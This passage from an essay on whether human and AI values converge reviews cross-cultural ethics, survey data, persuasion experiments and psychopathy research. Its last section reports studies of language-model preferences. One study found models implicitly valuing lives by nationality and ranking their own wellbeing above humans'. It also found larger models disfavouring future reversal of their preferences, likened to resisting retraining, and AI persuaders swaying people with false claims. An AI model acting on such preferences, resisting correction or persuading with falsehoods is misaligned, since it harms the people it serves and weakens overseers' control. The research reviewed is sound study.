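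They searched an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of the people they live among. The sample covered 60 societies in six regions, and the sources dated from 1704 to 2009. Of 3,460 relevant paragraphs, 761 gave some indication of whether people thought one of the seven behaviours was good or bad. These paragraphs yielded 962 observations, and in 961 of them people thought the behaviour was good. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open stealing because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

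| Behaviour | Societies with evidence that people think it good |
|---|---|
| Respecting other people's property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Being brave | 53% |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 15% |

The figure at the bottom is low because the researchers counted only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute, and few ethnographers had recorded any. It does not mean that most societies dislike fairness.

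These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that moral codes vary without limit, but they are less decisive than 961 out of 962 may seem. Coders could count a mere mention of "property rights" as approval, which made approval easy to find. An independent coder who did not know the hypothesis reached only moderate agreement with the researchers before they discussed their differences, although they never disagreed about whether a paragraph showed approval or disapproval.

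It is also unclear how much we can infer about terminal values from approval. People who want very different things can all find cooperation useful, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One villager may respect the elders for their own sake and another to keep the peace, but an ethnographer would probably describe both the same way.

Some of the seven rules can set people against each other even when everybody accepts them. Curry and colleagues counted going to war to defend one's group as group loyalty. Two neighbouring peoples can agree that a good man fights for his own side, but in a war each will still want the other to lose.

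The study could not measure how strongly people held each value, or which value won when two conflicted. The researchers had the impression that societies ranked the values differently, with family coming before the group in some places and after it in others. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that some anarchist communities would reject deference to superiors. He added that much of morality has little to do with cooperation. When people are outraged by a man having sex with a pig, for example, they are not complaining that he is a bad cooperator.

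### Did people become liberal because liberalism is true?

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that societies are slowly coming to agree, and that they are doing so because they are discovering moral truths. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, collects evidence that this outlook has been spreading for centuries. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. By modern standards there were no genuine democracies in 1800, whereas about half of all countries are democracies now. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, and slavery is now illegal in every country. Huemer's argument then runs roughly as follows:

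1. Attitudes to war, slavery, torture, women's votes and many other matters have all moved in the same direction, in nearly every part of the world.
2. Genetic change is too slow to explain this. American racial segregation laws ended in the 1960s, and not because racists had been having fewer children.
3. "The culture changed" only restates what needs explaining. If each change had its own local cause, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they all fitted a single moral outlook.
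4. If liberalism is correct, and people have even a modest ability to recognise moral truths, this is the pattern we should expect.

This can happen in small steps, without anyone seeing very far ahead. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that the state should tolerate other religions, but not atheists. Once people had accepted his position, it was easier for someone else to take the next step. Huemer thinks that reformers tend to be a little less biased than their neighbours, and so to argue better. They are also more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders, whom other people listen to. When he says that slavery ended because it was unjust, he is making a claim about how moral beliefs change, not claiming that injustice acted on anybody's brain. He thinks people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so it was predictable that they would eventually recognise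 the injustice of slavery and abolish it.

In *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019), Hopster replies that the same history fits anti-realism better. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests several explanations that do not need moral truth. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could easily have gone differently, for example if Germany had won the Second World War. Industrial economies may reward liberal societies. Countries may adopt one another's values to help them trade and avoid wars. Any of these could have changed attitudes on several issues at once, so Huemer is too quick to conclude that his opponents must rely on coincidence.

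Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the church's president received a revelation that Mormons should give it up, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, and a survey today would record it as moral agreement with other Americans, but it began with government pressure rather than a better argument. Britain similarly pressed many other countries to give up slavery, so the worldwide abolition of slavery is less of a coincidence than it would be if each country had decided separately.

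People who grew up with modern values will also tend to see history as progress towards them. Huemer says it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. But factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. Huemer could answer that this is a change in what people do, not in what they approve of, though that distinction may make little difference to the animals.

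Even if Huemer is right that better thinking made people more liberal, the reformers might have been working out what their neighbours already cared about, rather than discovering a truth independent of everyone. An abolitionist who asked a slaveholder how he would feel if someone sold his children was appealing to the slaveholder's existing love for them. If Yudkowsky is right that human beings share nearly the same moral standard, they could become more liberal by applying it more carefully, but the Space Cannibals, who don't share that standard, would have no reason to follow them.

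### Forty years of the World Values Survey

More recent evidence makes it doubtful that everybody is moving towards liberalism even now. The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples of people around the world since 1981. Forty of its questions about values appear in all seven rounds up to 2022, and 76 countries, with 406,185 respondents between them, have taken part in at least two rounds. The average answers of different countries have moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

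The increase is largest for questions about personal freedom and tolerance. The standard deviation of the countries' averages, which measures how spread out they are, rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia. It rose by 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in children. In the first round each country joined, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis chose obedience. In the latest, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

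Huemer could reply that countries moving toward the same values at different speeds can grow further apart before they converge. Canada and Hong Kong fit this pattern. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. The reply works less well for Pakistan, which moved in the opposite direction from Australia on obedience. On the seven questions where countries have diverged most, average answers across Asia and Africa have hardly moved in the liberal direction.

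The figures do not show that the gap will keep growing. Among 33 countries with answers from all three decades, values became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s but did not clearly change between the 2000s and the 2010s. Forty years is also short compared with the many centuries that Huemer's argument covers.

The survey also counts against the simplest economic explanation of liberal values. Over the same twenty years, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong, but their attitudes to homosexuality did not move closer together. Rich countries do tend to resemble other rich countries, but geographical closeness predicts similar values better than it used to, with the strength of the relationship rising from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. This is roughly what we would expect if people picked up values from their neighbours.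 It is harder to explain if good arguments are the main cause, since anyone with an internet connection can now read them. However, people may still hear most of their arguments from those who share their language or religion.

Most of these questions, however, are about practices, so the answers are weak evidence about ultimate goals. Two women might both care most about their children's welfare but disagree about whether divorce is justifiable, because a divorced mother can find work where one of them lives but not where the other does.

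### Disagreement that survives the facts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that did not depend on different factual beliefs. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he described his fieldwork among the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. Hopi children would catch small birds, tie strings to them and play with them so roughly that the birds often died. The adults did not seem to mind, although Brandt expected most other Americans to be appalled. He looked for a belief that could explain the difference, such as that birds felt no pain or would be rewarded after death, but found none. He concluded that the Hopi and other Americans probably had a basic difference in attitude.

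Brandt's method was sensible, but he could rule out only the explanations that occurred to him. We also don't know exactly what the two groups disagreed about. Many Americans who would never let a child torment a bird were willing to shoot one for sport. Perhaps both groups thought a bird's suffering mattered a little, but disagreed about which kinds of fun justified it. That could still be a disagreement about terminal values, but it is much smaller than one between people who care about animals and people who don't.

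In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for better evidence in research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on attitudes to honour in the United States. In one experiment, employers received a letter from a job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. Employers in the South and West sent more sympathetic replies than employers in the North. The replies did not differ in this way when the applicant admitted stealing cars, so the southern and western employers were not simply more forgiving of criminals. Doris and Plakias argued that it was hard to blame the difference on ignorance of the facts or faulty reasoning.

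A moral realist could answer that the employers had different beliefs about what happens to a man who ignores an insult. Nisbett and Cohen traced the southern attitude to herding, because thieves are less likely to steal from a herdsman with a reputation for violence. But few of the employers can have had herds to protect. If the attitude has outlived its original purpose, some southerners may now value honour for its own sake, much as people still value friends who are no longer useful to them.

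Professional philosophers are a useful comparison, because they have spent years studying one another's arguments. The PhilPapers Survey of 2020 questioned 1,785 of them, mostly from the English-speaking world. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26% towards anti-realism. On the question of which general theory of ethics is right, the answers were:

- virtue ethics, which starts from good character: 37%
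- deontology, which starts from duties and rights: 32%
- consequentialism, which judges actions by their results: 31%

Some respondents chose more than one moral theory. Most philosophers think there are moral truths, but no account of what makes actions right attracts even 40% of them. Their practical differences are smaller than this suggests, since supporters of all three theories condemn slavery. The results also don't refute Parfit's prediction that people would largely agree under ideal conditions, because those conditions haven't been met. But they do suggest that knowing the arguments is not enough to produce agreement.

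### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some proposals for the long-term future depend on how far human values would converge if people could think much better. The best known is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he published in 2004 as a possible goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed.

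The word "coherent" matters because Yudkowsky did not assume that everybody would agree about everything. If Anna and Ben would both come to oppose executions after enough thought, the AI would have a reason to prevent executions. If they would still disagree, or if the AI could not tell what they would think, it should leave the question alone. He also wanted people's wishes to be able to block something more easily than bring it about. The proposal therefore needs a reasonable amount of overlap between people, though not complete agreement, because with too little overlap the AI would have almost nothing to do.

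In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, read this proposal as assuming that people share a deep objective, which may be hidden from them, and that all their disagreements ultimately come from misunderstanding. They reject this picture and think that societies work despite "substantial internal misalignment that cannot be argued away". In their view, a society holds together through its ways of preventing and settling conflicts, such as laws and shared ideas of appropriate behaviour. They worry that an attempt to align everybody could end with one group imposing its values on the others.

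They are surely right that people can live together without sharing ultimate goals. Anna and Ben can both obey a court's decision about an execution that one of them thinks is wrong. But their obedience doesn't show what they would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Even if everyone in a society shared a hidden objective, they would still need courts, because nobody has found that objective yet. The objection is stronger as practical advice, because we know that courts and compromises work tolerably well, and we don't know whether people's extrapolated wishes would overlap.

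Extrapolation also raises the question of whose wishes count. Lewis feared that one generation might gain the power to choose the values of all later ones. In discussing this fear, Carlsmith observes that Yudkowsky's proposal would give this influence to people alive now. Even if they would all agree, their descendants might have wanted something else.

### Reflection and bargaining

In an essay, Forethought asks whether most people with power would eventually aim at the same good future. It calls the hopeful possibility "WAM-convergence", meaning convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivational. Most powerful people would have to reach the correct view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to act on it. They would also have to want to do good, whatever that turned out to be, rather than be devoted to one particular cause.

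The hope applies only under reasonably good conditions. If an early decision had permanently closed off the best futures, later agreement would come too late. But if the hope is justified, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future, because he would work out what was best and then want to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

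One reason to doubt that human values will converge is that people currently agree mostly about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With much more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds that feel undifferentiated bliss and have hardly any preferences, while the second might see little value in such minds.

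They also compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be close together whichever directions they take, so their closeness doesn't show that they will be close after 100 miles. If their directions differ by only one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Similarly, people may agree on moral questions now only because nobody has reflected on them for very long.

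The comparison leaves out the possibility that both walkers are heading for a mountain they can both see. A moral realist who thinks that people can recognise moral truths will expect their values to converge, however far apart they start. Freivogel's simulated agents became more compatible as they reflected, even though they had no moral truth to find. So the walking example shows why present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, but it isn't evidence that people's values will diverge.

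Superintelligent advisers might help by correcting factual mistakes and pointing out errors of reasoning that people would recognize once they saw them. Forethought expects AI eventually to be better at ethical reasoning than any human. But people could start from different values, choose advisers with different training, and approve of different ways of reflecting. Some might not care where the reflection led. Forethought also doubts that the methods behind past moral progress will be enough. Enslaved people and women could protest against their treatment, but chickens can't, and developers might design digital minds that never complain.

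Where agreement fails, people can still bargain. Forethought regards partial agreement combined with trade or compromise as the most likely route to a future that achieves most of what is possible, though only under the right conditions. A simple example shows why trade could achieve so much. Suppose one group mainly wants the Earth to be wilderness, while another mainly wants as many happy people as possible and doesn't much care where they live. Each scores the future out of 100:

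| | Value of controlling the Earth | Value of controlling all the other planets |
|---|---|---|
| Wilderness group | 90 | 10 |
| Happy-people group | 10 | 90 |

If each group controls half of the Earth and half of the other planets, each gets 50. If they trade so that one has the whole Earth and the other has all the other planets, each gets 90, even though neither has persuaded the other.

The gain depends on the two groups wanting different things. If both valued the Earth at 10 and the other planets at 90, any swap that helped one would hurt the other by the same amount. Two agents with exactly opposite utility functions could never make a deal that both preferred. Bargaining also requires each side to have something the other cannot take, and a way to ensure that both keep their promises.

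These arguments raised MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, assuming that humanity survives. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1% of what it could be. He increased this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on between 5% and 10% after studying them further. These numbers are personal judgements, and they are low because he and Moorhouse think that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. On that view, people could agree on nearly every question and still lose most of that value because of the few on which they differed.

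## Experiments on moral argument and moral motivation in people

Researchers can test the effect of a moral argument by giving it to some people and not to others, then comparing what the two groups think and do. They can't run this test on past events, for example to find out whether slavery would have ended without the abolitionists' arguments.

### A week on the ethics of meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,143 students taking introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of them studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied the ethics of giving to charity. The meat group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it for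 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute film at home that included footage from such farms. Cokelet and Singer expected these students to buy less meat afterwards, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students bought on campus. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The effect lasted at least several weeks. Most of it came from many students eating a little less meat, and the researchers found only one who seemed to have become a vegetarian.

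There were some reasons to doubt the result. Students did not join their discussion groups entirely at random, and vegetarians led all the discussions about meat. When the researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, only 10% of those who used them in each group chose food without meat. Students' opinions were also only weakly related to what they bought. The correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was −0.13, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

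Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer dealt with some of these problems in a second experiment, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). They taught Rachels's article to 730 students and showed the film in about half of the classes. Most of the discussion leaders ate meat this time. The share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and those who saw the film changed their opinions no more than those who didn't. But the researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students, whom they compared with 226 students from outside the courses.

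| Group | Purchases of $4.99 or more containing meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| First experiment, charity ethics | 52% | 52% |
| Second experiment, meat ethics with film | 51% | 37% |
| Second experiment, meat ethics without film | 50% | 47% |
| Second experiment, students outside the courses | 52% | 53% |

The small fall among students who did not see the film could easily be due to chance. When the researchers also counted cheaper purchases, the share containing meat fell from 30% to 25% in this group, a barely statistically significant drop, and from 30% to 21% among students who saw the film. So reading and discussion alone changed what students said about meat, but the film may have caused much of the change in what they bought.

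Other students may also have had a large influence. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% did, but the share ranged from 5% to 79% across classes. In one class, a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. After the first experiment, Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had mattered most and rational argument least. Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a bigger part.

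The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from a 2020 study by Andrew Jalil and two other economists, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise. It followed 215 students at another Californian college for an academic year. Some of them had a lesson on the effects of meat on the climate and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. The share of these students' meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year.

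### Do ethics professors behave better?

Schwitzgebel had expected no change because of his earlier research with the philosopher Joshua Rust. If moral argument improves people's behaviour, those who study it for a living should behave unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on many measures, including whether they gave to charity, replied to students' emails, kept in touch with their mothers and returned library books. They also looked at which German philosophers had joined the Nazi party in the 1930s. The ethicists behaved no better than the others.

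Ethicists had stricter opinions than other professors on some subjects. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* reports that almost 60% of the ethicists in one survey thought eating mammals was wrong, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and about 20% of professors in other subjects. The three groups differed much less in how much meat they said they ate. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the research with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better on most measures, but they reported eating less meat.

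These comparisons are observational, since nobody assigned professors to ethics at random. People who find it hard to behave well might be especially drawn to ethics, and studying it might then improve them without making them better than average. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that professors may mostly behave as their peers do, whatever they come to believe. They also suggest that philosophy may have already had its full effect on the professors when they were students. The results count against the idea that anyone who keeps studying moral arguments will keep improving, but they are compatible with a single argument affecting a student who hasn't heard it before.

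### Arguments and stories about charity

Meat purchases take weeks to track, so other researchers have used donations, which people can make in a few seconds. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, recruited 1,260 American adults and analysed the answers of the 975 who passed attention checks. Each had a chance to win $100 and decided beforehand how much of it to give to a charity working on global poverty.

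One group read an argument based on Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone thinks they should save a child in front of them, the argument went, and faraway children matter just as much. We may feel less for them only because our ancestors evolved in small groups that distrusted outsiders. Another group saw a picture of a girl called Aisha and read that charitable donations had helped her. Two groups received both appeals, in different orders, and a control group received neither. The average promises were:

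- No appeal: $35.66
- Argument: $41.83
- Aisha: $45.51
- Aisha, then the argument: $43.94
- The argument, then Aisha: $47.40

The argument and the picture did not differ significantly. Lindauer and colleagues conclude that a philosophical argument can increase donations, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. They used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction they had predicted. Their main test compared the argument with no appeal, and a two-sided version of it would find a difference this large about 7% of the time if the argument did nothing.

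The paragraph that opened both appeals might have raised donations by itself, with neither the pond argument nor Aisha's story adding much. It described the diseases that threaten poor children and said that effective aid agencies knew how to deal with them but lacked money, and the control group did not read it. People who read the argument also agreed no more strongly than the control group that they had a moral responsibility to help. So if the argument did make people more generous, it doesn't seem to have done so by convincing them that they had a duty to give.

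Other experiments have found stories more effective than arguments. In *Engaging charitable giving* (2022), Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May compared arguments for giving with a story about a child whose life had improved because of donations. Schwitzgebel summarised the result in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022). Schwitzgebel and McVey (2018) had found the same with one story and one argument, and confirmed it with four of each.

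Schwitzgebel wondered whether he was just bad at writing persuasive arguments. He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest, which he describes in Nautilus, for a fairly dry argument that would lead readers to donate more than people who had read part of a physics textbook. Singer and Lindauer won. They wrote that $25 could prevent a child in a poor country from going blind, and that most of us would pay a thousand times as much to save our own child's sight. They then argued that another child's suffering must matter at least a thousandth as much. This is a real argument, but it also gives readers a striking fact and reminds them how much they love their children.

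Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath ran three more donation experiments for *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* and still call the evidence on rational appeals inconclusive. Arguments can also have the opposite of their intended effect. In the first Riverside experiment, students who had read Singer's case against spending money on luxuries were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid such spending. They may have resented the criticism or realised how much they would have to give up.

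### Persuasion by AI systems

AI systems can argue with thousands of people at once, which allows much larger experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI system or a human tried to persuade someone to support a particular British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policies and prepared in advance. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

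The human debaters raised agreement with the policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, apparently because they said more. When the researchers limited the AI systems to about a human debater's length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

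False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which were which. The false claims had persuasive force without much rational force, since a made-up claim is not usually a good reason to change one's mind about a policy.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned some of the participants again five to ten months later. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

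Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with a professional fundraiser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, so it was mostly telling people how to help children, which they presumably already wanted to do. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

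### How to detect a new terminal value

None of these experiments shows that an argument gave anyone a new terminal value. Rachels's argument, for example, relies on the premise that animal suffering is bad, which most students probably already accepted.

Suppose that Anna thinks there is a 0.5 chance that hens suffer in cages. If she were certain that they did, she would pay an extra 40 cents a box for eggs from uncaged hens. As things are, she will pay 0.5 × 40 = 20 cents. After a class on animal ethics, she will pay 36 cents, which could have happened in two ways:

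- She now thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the hens suffer. Since 0.9 × 40 = 36, her concern for hens has not changed.
- She still thinks the chance is 0.5. Since 0.5 × 72 = 36, she would now pay 72 cents to prevent suffering she was certain about, so she cares more than she did.

Her shopping receipts would be the same in both cases. Even in the second case, the class might only have drawn her attention to something she already valued. She may have loved animals all her life without thinking of them in the supermarket. If so, we would expect the effect to fade as she forgot about the class, just as it did for the economics students. But fading wouldn't prove that her values had stayed the same, because people can also acquire a value and then lose it.

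A better experiment would measure beliefs and values separately. Before any teaching, researchers would ask people how likely it is that caged hens suffer. They would also ask people to choose between keeping some money and preventing a definite amount of suffering, with the facts stated and nobody watching. They would then assign people at random to one of four lessons:

1. Something unrelated to animals.
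2. Facts about farms.
3. The same facts, and a request to remember an animal they once cared about.
4. The same facts and request, followed by an argument that suffering is equally bad whoever feels it.

A year later, they would repeat both measurements. If the fourth group had become willing to give up more money than the third, even though both had the same beliefs about hens, the argument would have done more than supply facts or a reminder.

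A follower of Hume could still say that the argument had worked through some other value people already held, such as a dislike of being inconsistent. Researchers could test this by listing the likely values in advance and measuring them too. If the argument worked equally well on people who cared very little about anything on the list, the Humean would have to suppose that they had some value nobody had measured. That would always be possible, but less plausible with each value the researchers ruled out.

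### Psychopaths who give the right answers

People may also accept a moral conclusion without caring about it. Psychopaths are the usual example. Psychologists identify them by traits such as a lack of guilt and empathy, and by impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Many philosophers once thought that psychopaths didn't really understand morality, partly because of a 1995 study by the psychologist James Blair. He found that psychopaths, unlike other offenders, failed to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. But they tended to treat both as seriously wrong, and Blair suggested that they might have been trying to show that they had reformed.

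In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and asked which were morally wrong, meaning wrong even if no rule forbade them. They told the prisoners that half of the acts were morally wrong, so prisoners could not do well by calling every act wrong. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, although some components of the score predicted mistakes.

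Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser reached a similar conclusion using moral dilemmas in their 2010 paper *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record. All three groups thought it less acceptable to save several lives by physically attacking someone than by harming someone at a distance, for example by diverting a runaway trolley.

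The experiment supports the first half of this title better than the second. It measured what people judged permissible, not how much they cared, and the researchers inferred the indifference from what they already knew about psychopaths. Because it included only 14 psychopaths, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in judgement.

An internalist about motivation can also question the first half. Aharoni's prisoners had to match an official list, which they could have done by knowing what other people condemn. Hare had said long before that some people use moral words this way, calling an act wrong only in the sense that others call it wrong. A clever paperclip maximiser could pass both tests in the same way.

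### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The American philosopher Adina Roskies therefore looked for people who had certainly once understood morality. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she discussed patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower front of the brain. One of them, known as EVR, had been a successful accountant before surgeons removed a brain tumour. Afterwards he lost his job, went bankrupt and divorced twice, although he still had a high IQ and reasoned well about moral problems in the laboratory.

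Roskies argued that such patients refute internalism. They learned moral words in the ordinary way and still seem to understand them after the injury, but they often fail to act on their moral judgements. They also lack the slight sweating that most people show when they look at disturbing pictures, which Roskies took as evidence that their judgements do not motivate them.

Critics have challenged both parts of the argument. Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2007 that six patients with this kind of damage were unusually willing to approve of acts such as smothering a baby whose crying would give away a group of people in hiding. So the injury may affect moral judgement after all, at least in the hardest cases.

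The philosopher Jeanette Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine questioned the evidence about motivation in 2008. The patients did sweat when experimenters asked them to talk about the disturbing pictures instead of just looking at them. In the laboratory, experimenters also asked EVR what somebody in a story should do, which is different from deciding, in the middle of an argument with his wife, that he ought to apologise. His disasters seem to result more from bad decisions in general than from indifference to right and wrong.

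### Could any evidence settle the question?

Internalism says only that a sincere moral judgement provides some motivation, so ordinary weakness of will doesn't refute it. In the second Riverside experiment, 35% of the larger purchases by students who thought factory-farmed meat unethical still contained meat, compared with 50% for the other students. An internalist would expect this if the students' moral judgement gave them some motivation to avoid meat but their appetite sometimes outweighed it. To refute internalism, an externalist needs someone who makes the judgement and has no motivation at all to act on it, and it is very hard to show that someone's motivation is zero rather than very weak.

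It is also hard to show that the person has really made the judgement. If internalists treat the lack of motivation as proof that he hasn't, no experiment could count against them. To make their view testable, they would have to say in advance what a full moral judgement involves besides motivation. They might require someone to judge unfamiliar cases with no popular opinion to copy, to explain his answers, and to maintain that an act is wrong when everybody around him approves. If he did all this and still showed no sign of caring, it would be hard to insist that he was only repeating what other people say.

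Some internalists would make an exception for EVR. Michael Smith holds that moral judgements motivate people only to the extent that they are practically rational, so he could say that brain damage has made EVR irrational. Roskies objects that this makes internalism trivial if being rational just means being moved by one's moral judgements. Smith would need to define the irrationality in some other way, and psychologists could then test whether unmotivated patients have it.

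Experiments could therefore refute particular versions of internalism, but not the general idea, because its defenders can always add requirements for what counts as a "full" moral judgement. Experiments on humans could not prove it either, because even if every human cared at least a little about what they judged right, some other possible mind might not.

The dispute matters little in practice to anyone trying to persuade a psychopath not to kill. If he already gives the right answers and understands the reasons for them, another argument seems unlikely to help, whether or not his answers count as full moral judgements.

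## Studies of the values of language models

A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing can give the expected answer to a moral question without caring about it, just as a psychopath can pass a test of moral judgement. But models are much easier to study than people. Researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times, compare models of different sizes, and retrain a model to see what changes. If more intelligent minds tend towards the same values, more capable models should agree with one another more than less capable ones do.

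### Forced choices between 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. One of the 500 outcomes was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

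They then looked for a utility function that would account for each model's choices. Models sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers gave each outcome a spread of utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability, and it turns 0 into 0.5. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. When one set of means and variances predicts nearly all of a model's choices, the model's preferences fit a single ranking.

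Larger models fitted this description better. They also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

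Mazeika and colleagues compared models' utilities using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of utilities are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the negative of the other. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had more similar utilities. This pattern held across model families.

Part of this rise could come from larger models answering more consistently, rather than from their values being more alike. Suppose the real preferences of two small models have a similarity of 0.8, but chance accounts for half of the variation in each model's measured utilities. Their measured similarity will be about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the real preferences of two large models also have a similarity of 0.8, but chance accounts for only a tenth of the variation, their measured similarity will be about 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

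Moral argument also would not obviously lead to the values that emerged. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made choices that implied trading about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any country's people if asked directly.

The researchers also asked models about outcomes in which their own preferences would later reverse. Larger models disliked these outcomes more than smaller models did, especially when the preference was strong. This resembles Gandhi's refusal of the pill, but the models were only answering questions, so the result does not show that a model would resist retraining.

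### Do the preferences fit together?

It is fairly easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. Suppose a model prefers a new park to a new concert hall, and prefers larger parks to smaller ones. It should then prefer a larger park to the concert hall. If it doesn't, its preferences are circular in a way that the original list of choices would not have revealed.

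Researchers took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it over the statement.

Across 16 set-ups, some of them the same model with step-by-step reasoning on or off, the average pass rate was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, but they failed to carry this judgement over to comparisons with other things.

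The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also count against the idea that coherence simply grows with size:

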